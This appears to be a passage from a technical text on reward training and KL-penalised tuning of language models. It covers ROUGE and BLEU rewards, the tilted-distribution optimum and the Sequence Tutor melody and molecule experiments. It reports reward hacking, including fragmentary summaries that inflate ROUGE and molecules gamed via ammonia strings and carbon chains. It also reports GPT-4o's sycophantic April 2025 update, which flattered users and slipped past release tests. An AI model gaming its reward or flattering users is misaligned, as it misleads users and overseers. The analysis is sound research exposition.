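Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, observed this in news summarisation. They first trained a network by likelihood on 287,113 CNN and Daily Mail articles with their summaries, then continued training with a reward based on ROUGE, a family of scores for word overlap with a human summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L, which served as the reward, counts the longest series of words found in both texts in the same order. For each article, the network sampled one summary and produced another by greedy decoding. The sampled summary became more probable if it scored higher than the greedy one, and less probable if it scored lower.

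Another version combined this reward with the likelihood loss. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model produced it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Likelihood, then reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Likelihood, then both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE score wrote by far the worst summaries. Many ended in fragments. One, about a motor race, included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." and scored 50.00, while the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

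Fragments can raise a summary's ROUGE score because of how the score is calculated. The F1 version of ROUGE is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Adding words to a summary raises its score if the proportion that match is more than half the current score. At a score of 40%, just over one in five added words has to match, and words such as "in", "the" and "race" often do. When a summary is written in full sentences, a high overlap usually means that it covers the right points, but the formula doesn't require full sentences. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

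The model was mainly exploiting the reward, since the fragments themselves earned it. Adding the likelihood loss largely prevented this, because fragments are improbable in the training data. The model trained on both objectives kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and was rated slightly higher than the original model. Paulus and colleagues report no significance test for that small improvement, but the fall in readability from 6.76 to 4.18 with the reward alone is too large to be explained by a few careless raters.

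### Properties that the proxy does not measure

In the example with A, B and C, each output had its own score, so training could raise A without affecting anything else the model did. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt and prefix, so, as Choshen and colleagues note, an update for one context can change the probabilities in another. Later updates tend to correct side effects that lower the reward, but changes to properties the reward does not measure go uncorrected and can accumulate. This drift can affect even prompts that never occurred in the reward training.

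An early trial shows how hard it is to tell drift from exploitation. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) introduced MIXER, a method that moves gradually from likelihood to reward. It starts with a model trained by likelihood, then trains the last two or three tokens of each sequence with REINFORCE and the rest with the likelihood loss. After some passes through the data, it extends REINFORCE to another two or three tokens, and repeats this until REINFORCE covers the whole sequence. Ranzato and colleagues needed the gradual schedule because they could never get REINFORCE to work from a random starting point. A random model was choosing among about 10,000 words at each step, whereas a trained one was in effect choosing among 50.

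One task was to write a headline from the first sentence of a news story. Training on ROUGE-2 raised that score from 13.01 to 16.22, but BLEU fell from 8.16 to 5.80. Training on BLEU instead raised both scores, BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1.

The fall in BLEU could be drift in a property that the reward did not measure, or it could be exploitation, because the reward may have directly favoured padding. The version of ROUGE-2 used as the reward measured what share of the human headline's word pairs appeared in the output, so extra words did not lower the score. BLEU measures what share of the output's phrases appear in the human text, so extra words lower it. InstructGPT's lower benchmark scores are a clearer case of drift, because its reward did not measure performance on those tasks.

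Reading a tuned model's highest-scoring outputs can reveal exploitation of the reward, but drift from what the model learned from data may not be visible there. Finding drift requires testing abilities that the reward does not measure.

### Did the reward improve translation?

MIXER also raised BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73. However, scheduled sampling, which uses no reward, achieved about 80% of that gain, reaching 20.12. The reward mattered more for headlines, where scheduled sampling lowered the score to 12.18. Ranzato and colleagues used only automatic scores and measured each main result with the same score they had used as the reward, so these results do not show whether readers would have noticed any improvement.

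*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used human readers as well as BLEU to evaluate reward training. Google's engineers trained a large model by likelihood and then refined it using GLEU, a version of BLEU suited to single sentences, as the reward. They drew 15 samples for each sentence and subtracted the samples' mean reward from each sample's reward. They also kept the likelihood loss with a small weight, so this was not a test of the reward alone. BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French. For English to German it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, despite a gain of about 0.4 on the development set used to decide when to stop training.

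A better decoding rule, which needs no further training, could have produced part of the French gain. When beam search used only the model's probabilities, the refined model scored 1.7 BLEU higher than the unrefined one on the development set. When the search also corrected for length and untranslated words, the difference was 0.8.

Google's engineers combined eight models into one system and asked people to rate 500 French translations from 0 to 6. Refinement on the reward had raised the system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. The engineers suggested that the sample was too small, that the gain in BLEU was too small for people to notice, or that BLEU did not match what people value. The data don't show which explanation is right, so the trial is at most weak evidence of mild reward exploitation. Google left the reward stage out of its later experiments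 on production data.

Other groups continued to report gains. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) claimed the best result to date on a standard Chinese-to-English test, although they called the training unstable.

Choshen and colleagues questioned whether such gains came from the reward. They trained a German-to-English model by likelihood and continued with a reward based on BLEU, which raised the test score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

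A constant reward carries no information about quality, and the updates it produces average to zero. Without a baseline, however, each update makes the sampled token more probable, and that token was usually likely already. In simulations by Choshen and colleagues, a single such update lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In the translation model, training on the BLEU reward lowered it from 3.45 to 2.82. They therefore suspect that the concentration of probability itself, which they call the peakiness effect, improved the translations. This is plausible, because a sharper distribution often gives better text, as when a decoder lowers the temperature. If they are right, the same gain is available without reward training.

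Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied by testing a case where the model had more to learn from the reward. They used BLEU as the reward for translating TED talks and compared a model already trained on those talks with one trained on a different corpus.

| Further training | Model trained on the talks | Model trained on another corpus |
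|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient with average reward subtracted | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

Minimum risk training, a related method, compares several sampled translations of the same sentence. Supervised training on the talks reached 29.38 from the weaker starting point, so training on the reward achieved up to three-quarters of that gain without showing the model any human translations.

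At the usual learning rate, a constant reward made the weaker model worse, even though it concentrated the probabilities more than any informative reward did. At a tenth of that rate, it gained only 0.09 BLEU. BLEU improved when the rewards were rescaled so that some became negative, but the distribution did not become any more concentrated. The probabilities did become concentrated in these runs, but this cannot explain the gains.

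The two studies largely agree if the model's starting point is taken into account. Choshen and colleagues rewarded a model on the same data it had learned from, and in that setting Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found gains of only about 0.5 BLEU. When so little is left to learn, a small side effect can be mistaken for success. The studies still disagree on two results. A constant reward gained 0.41 BLEU in the first study but almost nothing in the second, even for the model already trained on the talks. Subtracting the average reward stopped learning in the first study but helped in the second. Differences in the training set-ups may explain these disagreements, but neither paper isolates them.

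When tuning on a reward gives a small improvement, a run with a constant reward is a useful control, because only the gain beyond that run's is due to the reward. With methods that subtract a group mean, such as GRPO, a constant reward would produce no update, but shuffling the rewards among the answers in each group serves the same purpose.

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

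OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

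Changing the weights in a combined reward can make training reinforce behaviour it previously discouraged, even if every reply still gets the same scores. Suppose that flattery lowers the main score by 0.2 and raises the user rating by 0.3. If the main score has a weight of 0.8 and the user rating 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.10. With equal weights of 0.5, it raises the total by 0.05.

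The model again exploited its reward, but unlike in the ROUGE experiment, it did not need to produce strange output to do so. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the proxy already overrated some normal responses. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without them. It also named the model's memory of earlier conversations as a factor in some cases.

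OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small user trial, in which people seemed to like the new version. Such trials use thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, much the same information as the new reward signal, so a model trained to earn approval could be expected to do well on them whether or not its replies had become more helpful.

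## Adding a penalty for leaving the original model

The most widely used way to protect what the reference model learned is to subtract a penalty from the average reward J. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model:

J_β(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is again the average over the policy's samples. The penalty starts at zero because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The weight β sets how much the average reward must rise to justify a given increase in divergence. At β = 2, a change that adds 0.1 to the divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.2. When β is zero, the objective is the average reward alone, and as β grows, the best policy approaches the reference model. For a model that answers prompts, the formula applies to each prompt separately, and training averages the results.

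### The tilted distribution

The penalised objective has an exact optimum, and finding it takes only algebra. As sums over all sequences, the objective is

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Taking out the factor −β combines the two sums:

J_β(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β }

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

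J_β(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The sum now looks like a KL divergence from π to the expression in the denominator. But that expression is not a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to one. Let Z be their total:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The last step multiplies and divides the denominator by Z, as *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* does in its version of the proof. The result is

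J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the same identity, which also implies that any other policy falls short of the optimum by β times its divergence from π*. Successful training reduces this divergence, which is different from the divergence from π_ref that the penalty measures.

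Dividing the formula for one sequence by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

With the penalty, two sequences with equal rewards keep their original odds, whereas the plain policy gradient favours whichever was already more likely. Only differences between rewards matter, which suits a learned reward model whose scores have no natural zero. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

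Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that this optimum follows from the objective and not from the training algorithm. It is the same for GRPO, for the older policy-gradient method PPO, and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A given run may not reach π*, because training may stop early or the network may be unable to represent π* exactly. A tuner cannot skip training by calculating π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible sequence.

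### Four sentences, one of them gibberish

Suppose the reference model can produce only four sentences, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 4. Their true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and −4, because D is gibberish that the proxy wrongly scores highest.

At β = 1, multiplying the four probabilities by exp(0), exp(1), exp(2) and exp(4) gives 0.50, 0.82, 1.40 and 0.55. These add up to Z = 3.27, so the probability of D under the tilted distribution is 0.55/3.27, or about 17%.

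| | A | B | C | D (gibberish) | KL from reference | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| β = 2 | 0.315 | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.047 | 0.11 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| β = 1 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.430 | 0.167 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.242 | 0.695 | 2.87 | 3.31 | −2.24 |

A weak push towards the reward raises the true reward, because the extra probability on C outweighs the extra probability on D. At β = 2, the true reward is close to the highest that any β can give. Below about β = 1.2, the tuned model has a lower true reward than the untuned one, although its proxy reward keeps rising as β falls. This over-optimisation happens despite the penalty, and imperfect training does not cause it, since every row is an exact optimum.

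The formula for odds shows why the penalty eventually fails as β falls. C starts out 19 times as likely as D, but D scores two points more, so D overtakes C once exp(2/β) exceeds 19, which happens when β falls below 0.68. If D had started with a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, it would still overtake C, at β = 0.26. Making the gibberish a hundred times rarer only delays the harm, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability. Even a large β fails if the proxy overrates D enough. At β = 2, D would overtake C if the proxy scored it at 7.9 instead of 4.

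The reference model rules out an output only if it gives that output a probability of exactly zero, because the tilt towards higher reward multiplies each probability by a finite number. Language models normally give every token some probability, so they rule out almost nothing.

### Fluency and variety

Splitting the logarithm of the ratio divides the penalty into two parts:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β E[log π_ref(y)] + β H(π)

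The first part rewards sequences that the reference model considers probable. The second is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes them as a reward for fluency and a reward for writing what the policy itself finds unlikely. In an implementation, each sampled sequence can earn a single adjusted reward:

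r′(y) = r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − β log π(y)

The adjusted reward for an output falls as the policy produces it more often, whereas an ordinary reward stays the same. In the example with β = 1, D's adjusted reward is the full 4 points when the policy first samples it. By the time D's probability has reached 0.167, the penalty has reduced that reward to 1.18. The other three sentences also earn 1.18 at that point, so none of the four has an advantage, the average policy gradient is zero, and training stops at a mixture of outputs.

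Leaving out the entropy bonus removes this balance. The remaining score, r(y) + β log π_ref(y), does not depend on the policy, so the optimum is again a single sequence. At β = 1, the scores of the four sentences are −0.69, −0.20, 0.34 and −0.61, so the best policy always writes C. When β falls below 0.68, the best policy switches to always writing D, and the true reward drops abruptly from 2 to −4. When β rises above 2.07, the best policy switches to always writing A.

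At β = 1, the incomplete penalty gives a higher true reward than the full one, 2 against 0.44, because the full penalty's entropy bonus keeps some probability on the gibberish. The incomplete penalty could be acceptable for a user who wants one output and has found a safe β, but a small change in β or in the reward can replace the entire output. With a large β, the policy also produces only the reference model's most probable sequence, which was empty for half the sentences in the translation experiment described earlier.

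Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) proved the connection in general in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*. When only deterministic policies are allowed, minimising the divergence from the target is equivalent to minimising the ordinary cost plus the negative log of each action's prior probability. Entropy makes no difference in this case because a deterministic policy has zero entropy. Jaques and colleagues compared the log-prior reward with the full penalty for generating melodies. The log-prior version learned a deterministic policy, which they considered unsuitable for generating sequences, so after training they converted its scores for the possible next notes back into probabilities and sampled from those.

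The entropy bonus doesn't work by itself either. Without the log-prior term, the optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), as if the reference model had assigned every sequence the same probability. In the four-sentence example at β = 1, this raises the share of gibberish from 17% to 83%. The problem is far worse with real vocabularies, because almost all possible token sequences are gibberish.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) includes samples that show both effects in a language model tuned to continue stories with a particular sentiment. Without a penalty, two continuations of a love story were the same meaningless string, which ended "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" With an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, set to target an entropy of 30 (about ten trillion equally likely texts), the two continuations differed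 but were still gibberish. A few samples are not a measurement, but they closely match the theory that an entropy bonus restores variety, while only the comparison with the reference model can restore coherent English.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as the posterior in Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence from the reward. A larger β makes this evidence weaker.

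If no reward is above zero, exp(r(y)/β) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability of accepting output y. The posterior is then the distribution of accepted outputs. Subtracting 4 from every proxy reward in the example meets this condition without changing the tilted distribution. At β = 1, one could draw sentences from the reference model and keep A with probability 0.018, B with 0.050, C with 0.135 and D always. The kept sentences would follow the β = 1 row of the table, but 94% of draws would be discarded, rising to almost 99% at β = 0.5. Filtering quickly becomes impractical for long texts and strong rewards.

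Reward training replaces the filter with a network that produces such samples directly. This is a form of variational inference, which searches a family of convenient distributions for the one closest to a posterior that is hard to sample from. The identity derived above shows that KL-penalised training does this, measuring closeness by the reverse KL divergence from policy to posterior. On this view, the penalty is a necessary part of the method rather than an added precaution, because without it the objective would have no posterior to approximate.

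In practice, this helps by separating the choice of target from the attempt to reach it, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling and inference. Either can fail. In the four-sentence example, all the harm comes from the target, so a better training algorithm would not help, and one that stopped early might do less damage. When filtered samples from the target are good but the trained policy's samples are poor, the fault is in the training, and rewriting the reward would be wasted effort. A tuner can make this comparison whenever β is large enough for the filter to keep a reasonable number of samples.

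Exponentiating a reward is also only one way to specify a target. For a chatbot that must never curse, Korbak and colleagues suggest removing every text that contains a curse from the reference distribution and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that their ratios stay the same. Banning D in this way while still applying the reward at β = 0.5 would raise the four-sentence model's average true reward from −2.24 to 1.75. But the ban needs a rule that recognises the gibberish, and people can't write a rule for a reward error they haven't noticed, which is mostly why such errors are dangerous.

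Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They observe that maximising reward without a divergence penalty leads to collapse. Generative distributional control, which approaches a target distribution by minimising forward KL, is not equivalent to reinforcement learning but gives comparable results. This is good evidence that the target distribution prevents the collapse. It is weaker evidence against the usual framework, because a KL-penalised run optimises the same quantity whether or not it is described as reinforcement learning.

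They also note that their view offers little help with choosing β or other training settings. It also doesn't explain why, in an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The tilted distribution partly explains this. For small departures from the reference model, its gain in reward is about σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the reference model's samples. For β = 2 in the example, this formula predicts a gain of 0.40, and the actual gain is 0.43. It remains unclear why a policy in the middle of training, which is not at any optimum and may have moved much further, should follow the same curve.

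In his thesis, Korbak also argues for the penalty on safety grounds. Nobody can be sure of having the right reward function, but human-written text contains a great deal of information about what people want, so staying close to it could keep a model's behaviour understandable to them. This argument is sound within limits. As the gibberish example shows, improbable behaviour stays rare only while the reward for it is small compared with β. Korbak also distinguishes the theorem, which concerns the optimum, from the stronger hypothesis that policies trained in practice behave like a reference model updated on evidence.

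### From control theory to language models

The penalty comes from control theory, where it was originally used to make calculations easier. In the mid-2000s, Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* considered systems that move between states on their own, with probabilities that a controller can change. Each change incurs a penalty based on the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the uncontrolled ones. This penalty makes the minimisation convex, so it has no misleading local optima. The Bellman equation, which defines each state's value in terms of the values of the states after it, becomes linear after an exponential transformation.

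The penalty also prevented a trivial answer. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that a controller that could choose any probabilities without penalty would always jump to the best-scoring state. Language models collapse onto a point mass in the same way when they maximise only a reward.

*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) applied the divergence to whole trajectories. The optimum is the uncontrolled distribution multiplied by the exponential of the negative cost, then normalised. This is the tilted distribution with costs in place of rewards. Finding the best way to control a system thus became a problem of statistical inference, which existing approximation methods could solve. One test was to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring of four positions. The first block could go left or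 right with equal success, and the optimal controller gave both moves the same probability.

In that setting, the uncontrolled system never makes physically impossible moves, so the optimal controller never makes them either. The guarantee became weaker when researchers applied the method to language, because a reference model gives nonsense a low but nonzero probability.

Rawlik and colleagues updated the prior in rounds. In each round, they found the best policy relative to the current prior, then made that policy the next prior. They proved that the average cost never rises from one round to the next, and conjectured that the policies approach an optimal one for the original problem. Changing the prior suited them because they wanted the lowest cost and didn't need to preserve anything from the original prior.

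*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques and colleagues, 2017) adapted these methods to the opposite purpose, using a network trained on data as a fixed prior. The paper divides the reward by a constant c, whereas later work multiplies the penalty by β, and the optimum is the same if c equals β. In 2019, Jaques and a partly different group used KL control to train dialogue agents on implicit signs of human preference. Later that year, Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with a reward model learned from human comparisons, and their method became the basis for InstructGPT and much of the work that followed.

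Ziegler and colleagues chose a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust β. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, gives the rule:

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ (1 + 0.1 eₜ), where eₜ = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

If the divergence is twice the target, the relative error is 1, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double. This slow response avoids large swings but cannot stop a policy from deteriorating within a few steps.

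Most developers have since gone back to a small constant β, and many recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty. Lambert notes that TRL, a popular training library, has removed its adaptive controller, and that open-instruct, the Allen Institute's training code, keeps β constant at 0.05.

Zhang proposes a return to a moving prior, measuring the divergence from whichever version of the policy generated the training samples. This suits large systems, where samples often come from a slightly outdated version, and it removes the need to keep a separate reference model in memory. But it gives up the protection that a fixed reference provides. Each round of training, if it reaches its optimum, multiplies the probabilities of the policy it started from by exp(r/β), so two rounds at β = 1 end at the same distribution as one round at β = 0.5. In the four-sentence example, the first round moves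 the policy by a divergence of 0.60 and the second by 0.74, each measured from its own starting point. After both rounds, the policy's divergence from the original model is 2.87, and it writes gibberish 69% of the time.

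## A complete case: melodies and molecules

The melody model in the Sequence Tutor experiments chooses among only 38 actions, and its reward is a short list of musical rules, so a reader can follow the whole tuning process, from the model's initial faults to the final results. Jaques and colleagues published the melody work in 2016 as RL Tuner and added an experiment on molecules in the 2017 version. Their constant c corresponds to β.

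### The untuned model and the rules

The training data were melodies from 30,000 songs, divided into steps of a sixteenth of a bar. The action at each step is one of 36 pitches, a "note off" that starts a rest, or a "no event" that lets the current note or rest continue. A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory of it, learned by likelihood training to predict the next action. On held-out melodies, its top prediction was right 92% of the time. Its average loss of 0.25 means it typically gave the correct action a probability of about 0.78.

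The melodies it generated were much worse than one would expect from these figures. 63.3% of the notes it played belonged to a run that repeated one note too often. The high accuracy is probably due in part to the many steps in a real melody that only hold a note already sounding. A network can predict those steps well without learning much about where a melody should go next.

Jaques and colleagues computed the proxy reward with a program based on advice from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint. The program awards points to melodies that stay in one key, start on the home note, use harmonious intervals, reverse direction after a large leap, and reach their highest and lowest notes only once. It deducts points when a note sounds more than four times in a row, or when a melody closely resembles itself a few beats later. It also awards points for motifs, meaning bars with at least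 three different notes, and for repeating an earlier motif. The researchers did not claim that these rules were necessary or sufficient for good music.

A policy that maximised the rules alone could settle on one simple tune that satisfies them. Magenta's *tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), a post from Google's music research project, gives this as the reason for keeping a fixed copy of the trained network. The copy is the reference model. For each note a that the policy adds to a melody s, the training program combines the reference model's log-probability with the points from the rules:

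log π_ref(a | s) + r(s, a) / c

Jaques and colleagues chose c = 0.5 because they liked the resulting melodies best. At that setting, the 100-point deduction for an excessive repeat becomes 200 units of log-probability. The reference model would have to make the repeated note about 10⁸⁷ times as probable as an alternative to outweigh the deduction, so this rule is in effect a ban. The 3 points for a unique highest or lowest note become 6 units, which is a factor of about 400 in probability.

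### Three learning rules

Sequence Tutor uses Q-learning instead of policy gradients. The network learns to predict the total reward that will follow each possible next action. During training, the program usually plays the action with the highest prediction and occasionally a random one. It stores each step and later trains the network on batches of these steps. A second copy of the network supplies the prediction targets. At each update, its weights move only 1% of the way towards those of the learning network, which keeps the targets from shifting too fast.

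The first version learns a value Q for each action:

Q(s, a) = log π_ref(a | s) + r(s, a)/c + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the melody after adding a, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ discounts later rewards. The objective uses the log-prior reward from the previous section without the entropy bonus, so the optimal policy is deterministic.

Ψ-learning, which Rawlik and colleagues devised for control problems, replaces the maximum with a sum over all next actions:

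Ψ(s, a) = log π_ref(a | s) + r(s, a)/c + γ log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

This is a soft Bellman equation. It is called "soft" because every continuation contributes to the value of a melody, with the best one contributing most. The policy samples each action with probability proportional to exp Ψ(s, a).

An example with no musical reward shows why the sum matters. Suppose the reference model opens with X or Y equally often. X has two equally likely continuations, and Y has only one. With no musical reward, the policy should match the reference model. Without a discount, Q-learning gives X a value of log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −1.39 and Y a value of −0.69. Even when these values are converted into probabilities for sampling, the probability of X falls from one half to one third because X has two continuations instead of one. Under Ψ-learning, the probabilities of X's two continuations add up to 1, whose logarithm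 is zero. Both openings therefore have a value of −0.69, and each keeps its probability of one half.

With γ = 1, the exact solution of the Ψ equation generates whole sequences from the tilted distribution of the previous section. The policy turns values into probabilities by subtracting the log-sum for the melody so far. The value of the preceding note includes that same log-sum, so over a complete sequence these terms cancel, except the first log-sum, which is log Z.

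G-learning stores only the part of the value that comes from the rules and brings in the reference model when the policy acts:

G(s, a) = r(s, a)/c + γ log Σ π_ref(a′ | s′) exp G(s′, a′)

The policy's probabilities are proportional to π_ref(a | s) exp G(s, a). Fox, Pakman and Tishby, who introduced G-learning, used a uniform prior to counter Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values. Substituting Ψ = log π_ref + G turns one equation into the other, so Ψ-learning and G-learning have the same optimum. Any difference between their results must come from how well the networks learned it.

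The melody experiment used a severe discount, γ = 0.5. A reward one beat later counted for 1/16 of its value, and a reward one bar later for 1/65,536. Rewards that depend on planning across bars therefore had almost no influence on earlier notes, and the optimum was no longer exactly the tilted distribution over whole melodies.

### What tuning did to the melodies

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each model and measured how well they followed the rules.

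| | Reference | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessive repeat | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
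| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

All three rules removed the excessive repeats, as expected when the penalty amounts to a ban. Motifs became more common, but they are easy to produce, since almost any bar of random pitches contains three different notes. Repeated motifs, which are closer to what a listener would call a theme, remained very rare. Unique highest notes became less common under every rule. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the small reward for such notes. The discount probably contributed too, because the reward came only at the end of the melody.

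The out-of-key notes under G-learning are harder to explain. Jaques and colleagues suggest that G-learning reached a different compromise between the data and the rules, because its melodies were the most probable under the reference model and earned slightly fewer points. But the reference model almost never played out of key, and the rules also penalised out-of-key notes, so a compromise should have stayed in key. A failure of training is more likely, since Ψ-learning has the same optimum and left only 0.6% of notes out of key. The starting point may have contributed, because every network began with the reference model's weights, which already reflect its probabilities, and G-learning then multiplies by those probabilities again. Two notes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would start at 0.69 and 0.31. This double counting could explain why the G melodies still contained short runs of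 repeated notes, but it doesn't explain the out-of-key notes.

### Did the prior help?

Jaques and colleagues also trained a policy on the rules alone, without the reference model's log-probabilities. The average log-probability of its notes under the reference model fell to −3.65, a probability of 0.026, or about one in 38. They describe this as essentially a random policy over the 38 actions, but a random policy would have scored lower. If the reference model gives one action a probability of 0.78 and divides the rest equally among the other 37, uniform choices average about −5.0. So the reward-only policy was probably not choosing notes at random, but it had lost most of what the reference model had learned about which note comes next.

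All three versions of Sequence Tutor kept their average log-probability above −3.65 over three million training steps. This is weak evidence that they preserved something valuable, because the log-probability was part of their reward but not part of the reward-only policy's. The measure also favours the original fault, repeated notes. The reference model gives these a high probability, so any policy that stops repeating notes has to play less probable ones.

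In a more independent test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose which of two melodies they preferred. In 192 ratings, all three tuned models did significantly better than the reference model (p < 0.001). Listeners also preferred the Q and Ψ melodies to the G melodies, even though the G melodies were the most probable under the reference model. There was no significant difference between Q and Ψ. When Jaques and colleagues raised c, the melodies became more probable under the reference model, but the researchers found them less pleasant.

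The study is good evidence that tuning improved a poor melody model. It cannot show that the prior contributed, because listeners never heard melodies from the reward-only policy. It also did not test the easiest remedy, a decoding rule that forbids a fifth repeat. Such a rule would have removed the worst fault without further training, and comparing the resulting melodies with those of the tuned model would have shown how much the other musical rules added.

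### Molecules that satisfied the wrong rules

In the second experiment, the network learned to write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a chemical structure as a string of characters. Amphetamine, for example, is CC(N)Cc1ccccc1. Only 30.3% of the untuned network's strings described a valid molecule.

The reward combined validity with three estimates from a chemistry program. The first, logP, measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water, which affects how it behaves as a drug. The second estimates how easy the molecule is to make. The third, QED, rates how closely the molecule resembles known drugs overall. The reward also penalised unrealistically large carbon rings.

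The model found two ways to exploit this reward. It repeatedly wrote "N", the one-character SMILES string for ammonia, which is a valid molecule. It also wrote long chains such as "CCCCC...", whose logP is unrealistically high. Jaques and colleagues then penalised any string shorter than the shortest in the training data, and any string with more consecutive carbon atoms than the data ever contained. These limits set fixed boundaries from the training data, whereas the log-probability term penalises each unlikely character. Someone had to notice each exploit before writing a rule against it.

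| | Reference | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Average logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Average penalty for difficult synthesis | 2.77 | 1.79 |
| Average QED (drug-likeness) | 0.678 | 0.417 |

These results come from 100,000 samples per model, with c = 2.85 and a discount of 0.95. The paper's text names Ψ-learning as the method, but its results table labels the column Q.

Drug-likeness (QED) fell by more than a third even though it was part of the reward. The tuned model tended to generate simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple strings are more likely to be valid and that they score well on logP and ease of synthesis. These gains outweighed the loss in QED. The reference model assigns a high probability to carbon, so the policy incurred little penalty for generating carbon-rich molecules. In general, a penalty for departing from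 the reference model offers little protection against an exploit to which that model already assigns a high probability. Jaques and colleagues propose a larger reward for QED and better rules based on chemical knowledge.

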